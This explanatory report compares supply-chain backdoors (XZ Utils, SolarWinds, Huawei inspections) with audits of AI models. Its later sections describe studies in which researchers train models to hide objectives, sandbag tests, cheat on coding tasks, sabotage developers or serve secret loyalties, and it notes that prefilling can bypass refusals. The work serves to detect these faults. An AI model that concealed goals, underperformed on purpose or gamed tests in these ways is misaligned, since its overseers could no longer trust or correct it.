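Freund raised the alarm 33 days after Tan published the first backdoored release, when the bad versions had reached mostly pre-release systems. Distributors withdrew them at once, and another volunteer began helping Collin maintain the project. Nobody paid compensation. XZ comes without a warranty, and a company that had spent a week checking its servers could have sought its money only from Collin, who was a hobbyist, or from Tan, whose name was false.

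### Testing the "many eyes" argument

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay from the late 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He argued that with enough testers and developers, someone will notice almost any problem and someone, not necessarily the same person, will find the fix obvious.

A formula makes the assumptions easier to see. If *n* people each have an independent chance *p* of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one of them does is

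1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each reviewer's chance of finding the flaw, *p*, is 3%, 100 reviewers have a 95% chance of finding it and 10 reviewers have a 26% chance. XZ was closer to having 10 reviewers, since about ten people were active in its chat channel and one of the two maintainers was the attacker. *p* was also close to zero for people who read only the repository, so having more of them would have helped little.

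Measurements of ordinary flaws don't suggest that openness makes discovery quick:

- *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), from the code-hosting company GitHub, found that a flaw typically goes undetected for 218 weeks, after which a fix takes 4.4 weeks. It warns that its method probably overstates the first figure.
- *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) found a median lifetime of 4.18 years in three open-source cryptographic libraries, which security specialists have every reason to read.
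- *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found average lifetimes of 847 to 1,473 days, depending on the collection of packages.

These figures exclude flaws that nobody has found, so the true lifetimes could be longer. Deliberately hidden flaws might last longer still. *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks* (2018) estimated the chance that programmers would come across or accidentally delete a planted flaw while editing the code around it. For several of the projects it studied, the chance was 20% or less even over many releases, because large parts of the code rarely changed.

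Raymond's claim holds up better after somebody notices a symptom. GitHub's figures show that detection takes about 50 times as long as repair. XZ followed the same pattern, as the backdoor went unnoticed for a month and then drew a very fast response. But more developers don't always mean faster repairs. *OSS Myths and Facts* (2024) found a median of about 87 days to fix vulnerabilities in two Apache projects with unusually many developers.

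The studies measured only open code, so they don't prove that closed software does better. The difference between 33 days to discovery for XZ Utils and 296 for Orion doesn't prove that open software is safer, either. Tan's backdoor was slow and caused crashes, while the one in Orion stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation and disguised its traffic as Orion's own. If Tan had written a faster backdoor, Freund would probably have had no reason to look.

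AI can now do some of the work of the missing reviewers. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 compared the compiled version of XZ 5.6.0 with an earlier one and marked the changes as malicious. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, judged the changes harmless when it used its own summaries of them, but recognised the attack when it used GPT-5's. The attack was already famous, so the models may have learned about it in training. Newer models are much stronger. The method needs only compiled programs, so a customer could use it on a closed product such as Orion, if the licence doesn't forbid taking the program apart.

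### Bills of materials and reproducible builds

After SolarWinds, governments and developers promoted several checks on how suppliers make software. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, matched possible defences to the stages of the XZ attack, which is a useful approach because a defence can be sound and still cover the wrong stage. The same exercise for both attacks gives mixed results:

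| Check | SolarWinds | XZ Utils |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verify the release's signature | Passes, because SolarWinds signed the poisoned build | Passes, because Tan signed the release |
| Read the source code in the repository | Finds nothing | Finds only test files that look damaged |
| Rebuild the product on a clean machine and compare | Exposes the difference | Finds nothing if the rebuild starts from the release package |
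| Compare the release package with the repository | Finds nothing, because the attack came later, during the build | Exposes the extra instruction, among many innocent differences |
| Consult a bill of materials | Helps to find affected customers afterwards | Helps to find affected machines afterwards |

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a product. It would not have revealed either backdoor, since the lists would correctly have named Orion's own files and XZ 5.6.0. An SBOM is useful after the discovery, when an organisation has to find out quickly which of its servers contain the bad version. But the list has to describe the program as it was actually built. A list based on OpenSSH's official source code would have left out XZ, which was included only through the distributors' modification of OpenSSH.

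A build is reproducible if different people can compile the same source code and get bit-for-bit identical files. Programmers first have to remove harmless variations, such as the time of the build. Any remaining difference is suspicious, so an attacker would have to compromise every machine that builds the program to avoid detection. Comparing builds would have worked well against the SolarWinds attack, and the company has since started building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results.

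Customers of a closed product cannot repeat that comparison, because they don't have the source code. Inspectors who can see the code must still establish that it matches what the supplier ships, which was a serious difficulty when Britain inspected Huawei's source code. With XZ, reproducible builds would have helped only if they had started from the repository, because two people who compiled Tan's release package would have produced the same backdoor and concluded that nothing was wrong. Arch Linux, another distributor, switched to building XZ from the repository on March 28, the day Freund reported the backdoor.

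Some researchers want more than one person to approve each release. That would have removed Tan's sole control over releases, but Tan had apparently already invented several people to pressure Collin, and could have invented a reviewer too.

### The rise and fall of the US attestation rule

The US government also turned to suppliers' promises. An executive order issued in May 2021, five months after the SolarWinds backdoor was discovered, led to a rule for companies selling software to federal agencies. The rule required them to sign an attestation that they followed certain secure development practices, including protecting the build environment. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the rule in September 2022 and approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

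OMB withdrew the rule on January 23, 2026, criticizing its "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" for putting compliance ahead of real investment in security (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). OMB also argued that the rule failed to address insecure hardware. The administration had earlier dropped a plan to write the attestations into federal procurement regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

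Agencies may still use the form and may decide whether to ask for bills of materials. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes this as a move away from a single approach. The change could let an agency ask more of a network monitor supplier than of a font supplier. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for suppliers, who may now face different demands from each agency.

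The complaint that attestation is burdensome is only partly convincing. Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry's security association SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode's members had not found it "especially burdensome", because a company with a mature security programme does most of the work anyway. His main criticism was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own framework.

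OMB had a better point when it called the process unproven. SolarWinds did not know about the intruders, so it might well have signed such a form in early 2020. A signed form is useful mainly if someone later checks it and acts if it is false, but the SEC had dropped its case over SolarWinds' security statement two months before OMB withdrew the rule. The rule would not have covered XZ either, because it exempted free software that agencies obtained directly. Even without that exemption, the person best placed to sign for version 5.6.0 would have been Jia Tan, who planted the backdoor.

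### Source code can be read, model weights cannot

Freund could show that the backdoor existed by pointing to a line of text. Another programmer could read the line, see what it did and agree that it didn't belong there. A language model's weights contain no such line, because a single behaviour can depend on many of the billions of weights together. A person can look at every weight and still be unable to tell what the model will do.

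Comparing versions is also less helpful for AI models. The backdoored XZ package differed from the repository in a limited number of files, which a person could check one by one. Further training may change nearly all of a model's weights, whether the purpose is to improve its French or to plant a backdoor.

Freund began his search because the backdoor's extra code made his computer do extra work. That clue would probably be missing too, because a language model of the usual design does about the same amount of arithmetic for each fragment of text, whatever the content. If the bank's loan assistant had a backdoor in its weights, a trigger would not noticeably increase the processor's work.

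Outsiders can repeat the build only for a fully open model. Even an honest repeat may not give identical weights, because small differences in the order of the calculations can grow during training. The examiner would then have to judge whether two slightly different models behave alike, including on inputs nobody has thought to try.

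## Britain's inspection of Huawei's source code

Outsiders could read all of XZ's source code and none of Orion's. Britain tried something in between with Huawei, the Chinese company whose equipment is widespread in British phone and broadband networks. Huawei kept its code secret from the public, but from November 2010 it let a small group of security-cleared inspectors examine it at Huawei's expense.

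### Who ran the inspection

The inspectors worked at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The centre belonged to Huawei and had 38 staff at the end of 2018. All of them needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, directed the technical work. It approved the list of products to examine and led the appointment of senior staff. From 2014, an Oversight Board reported every year to the government's National Security Adviser on whether the evaluation centre was independent and competent. The head of the NCSC chaired the Board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and BT and Vodafone had seats. The Board's terms of reference, printed in the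 *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*, gave GCHQ the final say in any disagreement. The government paid Ernst & Young to check each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

Huawei paid for its own inspection, as a company does for a SOC 2 report, but it could not pick a lenient inspector. The centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected network operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could keep the details from Huawei while operators protected themselves, as it did in 2019.

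Huawei still had some influence over the work. In 2020 it was late in delivering hardware for six of nine requests, though the Board found that this did no harm. The Board was more worried by a "contractual matter" that limited the NCSC's choice of products to examine that year, but did not explain what it was.

The inspectors had source code, equipment and working copies of operators' networks. They completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. But the government could only advise operators to act on the results. One operator went ahead with a text-messaging system even though the system's evaluation had run into problems.

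### Matching the inspected code to the installed code

The inspectors read source code, so they had to show that compiling it produced the binaries (the files that ran on the equipment in British networks). They called this match binary equivalence. It relies on the same principle as the reproducible builds that would have exposed the SolarWinds attack.

The centre first tried to do this in 2011 and failed because it did not have all the code. Staff at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought. That may have been an innocent way to prepare a delivery, but it meant the inspectors had been examining an incomplete product. In December 2016 Huawei promised to send everything. When it delivered the code again in 2017, every new package contained more code than before.

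The full code did not solve the problem, because Huawei could not reliably repeat its own builds. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs, and some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same source. Huawei and the inspectors worked on four products and got one, a broadband product, to build repeatably. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked. So when the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* came out in March 2019, more than eight years after the centre opened, the centre had not matched Huawei's source code to any product running in a British network.

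Progress was faster after that. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* recorded matches for eight product builds, and Huawei promised to extend the matching to all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The Board doubted this would last, because Huawei was doing the matching as a special project for Britain rather than as a routine part of building software. Operators also ran different versions of the same product. Four operators had five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them, and the centre had to analyse each one.

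A match shows only that the inspectors read the right code. The code can still be bad.

### What the inspectors found in the code

The most detailed findings concern a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network. The inspectors looked at one circuit board that handled traffic from outside and counted the functions its software used to copy and format data. Such a function is unsafe if it does not check whether the data will fit in the memory reserved for it, because an attacker may be able to send too much data, overwrite the neighbouring memory and take control of the equipment.

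| Operation | Calls to safe functions | Calls to unsafe functions | Unsafe share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying blocks of memory | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | 11% |
| Copying text | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | 22% |
| Formatting text | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | 9% |

Huawei's coding rules banned the unsafe functions, but some programmers got around the rules by defining a function with "SAFE" in its name that simply called the unsafe one. Someone who read only the source code could easily have mistaken those calls for safe ones, but the inspectors counted calls in the binary. The Board concluded that some developers might be deliberately hiding bad code instead of fixing it.

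The same product contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, along with 304 partial copies. Each copy needs its own update when someone discovers a flaw. Huawei cut these to six full and 17 partial copies in a later release, but that release still appeared to contain code vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

### Promised repairs and the Board's verdicts

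In May 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* assured the National Security Adviser that any risks from Huawei's role had been "sufficiently mitigated". From 2018 the Board gave only "limited assurance".

| Report | Verdict | Matching source to binary | Repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | Not achieved, and the centre lacked the full code | Huawei rejects the centre's findings on its build process that year |
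| 2018 | Limited assurance | One product, not yet installed | Talks begin on replacing an old operating system |
| 2019 | Limited assurance | Still no installed product | "No material progress" |
| 2020 | Limited assurance | Eight builds | 17% of circuit boards with the old system dealt with |
| 2021 | "No overall improvement" in quality | On schedule | 25% of those boards left to deal with |

The old operating system shows how slow repairs could be. Its maker was due to end normal support in 2020, but Huawei had built it into products that would stay in use for longer. The NCSC noticed the problem on a visit to Shenzhen in September 2017. Replacement took 18 months to begin, and some boards needed new hardware. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei and the operators dealt with another 35% of the boards during 2020, while 23% reached the end of their supported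 life. Nearly a third of the reduction from 100% to 25% therefore came from boards that were no longer counted because their supported life had ended.

Repairs could also create new problems. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them on time, but the fix added a command that switched off a whole layer of protective checks.

Huawei's biggest promise was to spend $2 billion over five years on improving how it writes software. The Board called this "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". A year later the NCSC still had not seen a credible plan. When the 2021 report came out, Huawei told the trade magazine Capacity (*Try harder disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*) that the Board had found "sustained progress". The Board had found this only on the particular faults that inspectors had already pointed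 out, and inspectors kept finding the same kinds of mistakes in new products.

### Bad engineering is not evidence of a backdoor, or of its absence

People drew opposite conclusions from the 2019 report. The law firm Skadden wrote in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) that the report strengthened the US government's concerns about the company. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said in a company statement (2019) that the report showed that "Huawei's equipment has no backdoors".

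The report supports neither a charge of sabotage nor Guo's claim. The NCSC said it did not believe that the defects came from Chinese state interference. That judgement covers only the defects it had found, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor that the inspectors missed.

How reassuring a failed search should be depends on how good the search was. Let *b* be the probability, before the search, that a product contains a backdoor, and *s* the chance that inspectors would find one if it were there. If they find nothing, the probability falls to

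*b*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *bs*).

Suppose *b* is 5%. If a search finds nothing, *b* falls to about 0.5% if the search would catch 90% of backdoors, but only to about 3.6% if it would catch 30%. These numbers are invented, but Huawei's poor engineering clearly lowered *s*. A deliberate flaw among roughly 1,200 unsafe function calls would look like one more mistake. Until the centre could match source to binary, an attacker could also have put a backdoor in the product without putting it in the code sent to Banbury.

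Inspection also couldn't reveal what Huawei might do later. In its advice on high-risk suppliers, the NCSC (2020) noted that the Chinese state had carried out cyber attacks on Britain and could use a 2017 law to order Huawei to act against the country. Checking the code already installed couldn't rule out either risk, since an order could arrive before the next software update. The NCSC therefore advised operators, in addition to inspection, to keep Huawei out of the sensitive core of their networks and to cap its share of the 5G and full-fibre access networks, which connect customers, at 35%.

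### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

That advice came out in January 2020, after two years of reports that gave limited assurance. The government had read them and still thought it could manage the risk. Six months later it banned operators from buying Huawei's 5G equipment after December 31, 2020 and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

In between, on May 15, the United States had tightened its sanctions, cutting Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) gave this as the reason for the change. The NCSC's summary of its analysis explained how the sanctions affected Britain:

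- The centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was itself under sanctions, so Huawei might be unable to send it equipment, designs or binaries.
- Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips, perhaps made with new and untested tools. Checking the results would be extremely hard and might be impossible.
- Huawei might run short of parts within three to twelve months.

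Politics also mattered. Computer Weekly's *Huawei technology banned from UK national comms infrastructure* describes a revolt by Conservative MPs and heavy American pressure for a complete ban. The sanctions may have given ministers a technical reason for a ban they were already finding hard to refuse. But the details of the decision fit the NCSC's explanation. Operators could keep using old equipment for years despite its known faults, but they could not buy new Huawei equipment, which the inspectors might never be able to understand.

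Britain's trust had rested on detailed knowledge of particular products, and much of that knowledge would lose its value once Huawei redesigned them. Another country's government had also been able to stop the inspection without taking any action at the centre in Banbury. Huawei and the NCSC got round the immediate obstacle in November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company that was not under sanctions. The oversight committee has since closed. TelcoTitans reported in June 2024, in *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, that the responsible department had replaced it with internal arrangements.

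### Did the scheme work?

The NCSC called the discovery of so many faults a sign of "the model working properly". Operators learned of several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 alone, and as far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited the ones found by 2019 in Britain. Huawei's competitors faced no comparable public inspection, so their code could have been just as bad. Huawei made a similar point when it called for all suppliers to meet the same standard, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*.

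A sceptic could reply that this defence would fit almost any result, since finding few problems makes the equipment look safe and finding many makes the scheme look effective. The stronger complaint is about 2016, when the Board gave the government false comfort by saying that the risks were under control, although the inspectors had incomplete code and could not match it to anything in use. The later reports are much harder to criticise on this ground, because they said openly how little assurance they could give.

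The scheme was good at finding faults but much worse at getting Huawei to change how it worked. British officials first demanded proper control of Huawei's build process in 2010, and in 2018 the inspectors were still finding old code left on its build machines.

### Matching and bad reports in AI

Someone who inspects an AI model has one advantage over the staff in Banbury, because the weights run as they are, without first being compiled into a different file. The inspector can compute a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the file on the supplier's servers.

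Checking a model by its hash is harder in practice, because suppliers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Compression changes the hash, so the inspector would have to test whether the compressed copy behaves like the original. The hash also doesn't cover the standing instructions, filters and routing around the model. It has to come from the machine that serves the customers, which the supplier controls, though outsiders have other ways to check which model a service runs. If the bank's supplier keeps five versions for different customers, as Huawei did with its base stations, inspecting one may reveal little about the bank's.

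Speed is a further problem. The centre examined each product about every two years, while an AI supplier may replace its model within months. The findings of a six-month inspection could be out of date before the report is finished.

The bank also needs to decide how it will respond if an inspector finds faults but no evidence of bad intent. For example, the loan assistant might give inconsistent advice that the supplier can't explain, with no sign that anyone trained it to favour expensive loans. The bank could carry on as before and ask for improvements, which is roughly what Britain did with Huawei for several years. Or it could write the consequences into the contract before the inspection starts. After one bad report, the assistant might be limited to general questions. If the supplier then missed the deadline for repairs, the bank could move its customers to a second supplier without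 paying a penalty.

That only works if the bank has kept a second supplier ready, which costs money every year, even when the reports are good. British operators had been told to use two suppliers in their access networks for much the same reason. Even so, the government gave them seven years to remove Huawei from their 5G networks.

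## Experiments in which auditors look for a model's hidden behaviour

Nobody knows what share of Huawei's faults the inspectors in Banbury missed, because nobody had a complete list to compare with theirs. Researchers who study AI audits can avoid this problem by training a fault into a model themselves, giving the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and counting how often the auditors find it. They can also vary what the auditors are allowed to see, to measure how much access helps.

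### The argument for looking inside

Early arguments for giving auditors deeper access rested mostly on what each kind of access lets them do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compared black-box with white-box access, and also described "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. At the time, outside audits of the leading private models had relied mainly on black-box access.

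Black-box testers can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. They can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but no number of good answers proves that there is none. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. With the weights, auditors can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, instead of trying changes at random. They can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back.

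Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but with white-box access, they could also check whether the model's internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. If it doesn't, the model is very unlikely to be adjusting its answers to their politics. That would be strong evidence, but auditors will probably rarely find it, because a capable model's internal activity is likely to differ with users' politics whether or not it panders.

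*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box tests because they work on any kind of model and their results show how the system would behave in practice. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when auditors need more access.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on documents about supposed errors in reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. According to the documents, these graders gave high scores to odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the errors and to conceal its objective. The model also took up habits that were only described in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general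 aim of getting high scores from the graders. The bank's loan assistant has a similar fault, because it learned to give whatever advice led to a signed loan.

Four teams looked for what was wrong with the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this contrast as a direct test of access.

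Four teams are too few to settle the question, since the fourth might have failed because it was less skilled or unlucky. The successful teams read the model's internal activity, searched its training data and tried to trick it into revealing its hidden behaviour. They had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more.

Human teams also cannot replay the game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that played it instead. In one run, the investigator read the model's internal activity, guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed the guess by talking to the model. A single investigator found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck to an early idea. When Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings,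 the rate rose to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and for searching the training data were both key to finding the objective. Anthropic had developed the investigator on the same game, so the percentages may overstate its ability.

Better white-box tools might make up for missing training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* presents a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary English. On an automated auditing test, investigators with this tool did better than those with alternatives, and could succeed even without the training data.

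### AuditBench's 56 models

A single planted objective can't show whether a tool works in general, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models to audit. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain circumstances, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

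Sheshadri and colleagues created four versions of each behaviour. They planted it with either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to admit it. Without this concealment training, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts. The stronger method cut that to about 2%.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025. After each investigation it gave ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

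| Tool | What it lets the investigator do | Success across all 56 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain chat | Set standing instructions, ask questions and follow up | 35.5% |
| Prefilling | Write the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue | About 35% |
| User sampling | Make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply | About 35% |
| Text completion | Give the model raw text, without any chat formatting, and let it continue | About 35% |
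| Prefilling in bulk | Have a helper model write up to 100 varied prompts at a time and run them all | 51.6% |
| User sampling in bulk | The same, for user messages | 53.2% |
| Text completion in bulk | The same, for raw text | 58.0% |
| Petri | Read 50 suspicious conversations that Petri, an automatic tester, has already held with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Push the model's internal activity in a direction linked to honest answers | 22.3% |
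| Prefill steering | Push it towards the state in which prefilled words draw out admissions | One of the two best white-box tools |
| Activation oracle | Ask a second model, trained to interpret internal activity, what it contains | One of the two best white-box tools |
| Sparse autoencoder | Break internal activity into labelled features, such as "AI regulation" | Little benefit overall |
| Logit lens | See which words the model is leaning towards partway through its calculation | Little benefit overall |

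The investigator had plain chat in every run, so each of the other rows shows its results with one additional tool. The last six rows are for Petri, a black-box tool, and the five white-box tools. None of the white-box tools matched the bulk black-box tools.

These averages hide large differences between the four groups of models:

| How the researchers trained the models | White-box tools compared with plain chat | Text completion in bulk |
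| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents, weaker concealment | 46.9% on average, up from 40.2% | 86.6% |
| Documents, stronger concealment | 3.5 points worse on average | 82.6% |
| Conversations, weaker concealment | About the same, at roughly 34% | Modest gain |
| Conversations, stronger concealment | 3.8 points worse on average | At most 2.1 points better than chat |

Text completion leads because of its results on the document-trained models. These models learned their behaviour from ordinary prose, so asking them to continue ordinary prose unsurprisingly brings it out. Each group has the same number of models and runs, so text completion's overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained with conversations. Nobody knows which group most resembles a commercial model with a real hidden fault, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn against trusting a tool that works on only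 one group.

The ranking of tools isn't fixed either. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested an improved form of honesty steering on the document-trained models. The investigator succeeded in about 83% to 91% of runs, compared with 35% to 39% with the original version. That puts a white-box tool level with the best black-box one on these models, so AuditBench's results reflect the particular tools tested more than what auditors could learn from the weights.

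A buyer can use these success rates to judge how reassuring a failed search is. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has a hidden fault, and an auditor makes ten guesses, all of which prove wrong when checked. By the formula applied to Huawei, the chance falls to 3.3% if the auditor's method succeeds as often as plain chat did in AuditBench, and to 2.2% if it succeeds as often as bulk text completion. With the 22% average success rate across all tools for the hardest group of models, the chance falls only to 3.9%.

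### Why useful evidence often failed to help

Some tools made a big difference in particular cases. One hidden behaviour was a bias against AI regulation that appeared when users discussed specific laws. In the document-trained version with weaker concealment, the investigator found this bias in one of 16 runs using only plain chat. With the sparse autoencoder, the investigator saw features related to AI governance, asked about AI policy and found the bias in eight runs. The investigator found it in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two bulk black-box tools.

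No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. Bulk user sampling, in which the model writes many users' messages itself, exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies. A tester who used only plain chat would have had to think of claiming to work at Anthropic.

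More often, a tool produced good evidence and the investigator still failed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and found several causes. Investigators often neglected their tools, and they never used ordinary text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When they used prefilling, they often supplied words the model would probably have said anyway.

Some tools misled investigators. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to misconduct they did not engage in, and investigators wasted time on it. Investigators who read Petri's summaries asked the model only about a third as many questions as those with plain chat. They caught a model that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for those with plain chat. But they caught a model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60.

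Investigators also failed to work out what the evidence meant. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test answers and presenting it as a full solution. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the right area, competitive programming, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not check whether the model cheated.

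A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably make better use of the evidence, and stronger models were already available in early 2026. For now, a bank that negotiates access to a model's internals also needs an auditor who can use the readings to design a test of the advice its borrowers get.

### "Black-box" tools that customers may not have

The best tools in AuditBench count as black-box because they do not read the model's internal activity, but they need more control than many paying customers have. In prefilling, the tester writes the start of the model's answer. Text completion and user sampling require the tester to remove or rearrange the hidden markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Sheshadri and colleagues could do this because they ran the models themselves.

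Suppliers differ on whether developers can prefill a model's answer, meaning write its beginning, and their rules change. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended the technique. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards do not support it, even through Amazon's or Google's cloud, as Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) explains. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists DeepSeek and Mistral as services that allow prefilling. It also still lists Anthropic, which is out of date for the newer models.

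Anthropic has since restricted other kinds of editing. With Claude Fable 5.2, customers can no longer change the messages or instructions around the model's recorded reasoning partway through a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says this protects against distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's outputs, and offers workarounds for legitimate uses. Suppliers also have a safety reason to restrict prefilling, because forcing the first words of an answer can get round a model's refusals. Both kinds of restriction also make an honest auditor's work harder.

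Raw text completion is even harder to get from a closed chat service, because these services normally add the hidden markers on their own servers. A bank that runs an open-weight model itself can use all three techniques without asking permission.

A customer of a closed model should therefore use the plain-chat rate of 35.5% as its benchmark, not the 58.0%. It might do better by combining plain chat with ordinary questions generated in bulk, which any customer can do, but AuditBench did not test this. A contract that grants "black-box access" for testing should specify whether this includes prefilling and text completion. Under GSA's clause, for example, a supplier could argue that an ordinary chat interface satisfies its best-efforts duty to provide testing tools.

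### False alarms

AuditBench does not penalise wrong guesses, so an investigator that makes nine wrong guesses and one correct one succeeds. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, whereas a real auditor also has to recognise when a model has no hidden behaviour.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, in which auditors tried to identify models that were sandbagging. A sandbagging model hides its abilities during a test, which could lead a developer to release something more dangerous than it appears. The auditors received five models, two sandbagging and three innocent. They had 160 person-hours to question the models and to use probes, small classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three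 innocent models.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the sandbagging models' full abilities. This helped the auditors identify the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging.

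Probes were more useful than reading the models' answers, but they also produced false alarms. The opposing team had given some models harmless oddities, such as frequent double negatives, to confuse the auditors. With few models and one team of auditors, the experiment can't give a reliable error rate, but it shows that auditors with white-box access still need judgement.

Auditors did much better when the models had not been trained to hide their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit methods on models they had trained to sabotage the company. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models.

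### What each kind of access is good for

The kind of access an auditor needs depends on the fault they are looking for. Goyal and colleagues varied how many answers an auditor could collect and how much of the model's internals the auditor could see, and measured the effect on different audit tasks.

One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people on average. Collecting more answers reduced the error much more than seeing inside the model did, because the answers already contain the information. Goyal and colleagues used small artificial classifiers for this task, but the same reasoning applies to any fault that is an average tendency in a model's answers, such as the bank's loan-steering. A test with enough invented borrowers could measure that steering, and access to the weights would probably add little.

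Access to a model's internal activity helped far more with detecting lies by language models. The researchers trained detectors on labelled examples and measured how often each rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. Guessing would score 50%. Detectors averaged 90% when trained on 3,000 examples without internal activity, and 92% when trained on only 100 examples with the activity of one internal layer. Adding more layers helped little, which suggests that a supplier could give auditors most of the benefit by sharing a small part of the model's internal activity.

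With full access and the most data, these detectors scored an average of 99% on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 67% on other kinds. More training examples sometimes made them worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, probably because they became too specialised. Such a tool can work well for an auditor looking for one known fault, but there are often no labelled examples of hidden faults.

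Inspecting training data can reveal both a fault and its source. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box auditors detected nothing when they did not know whom a model secretly served, but screening the training data found the planted examples.

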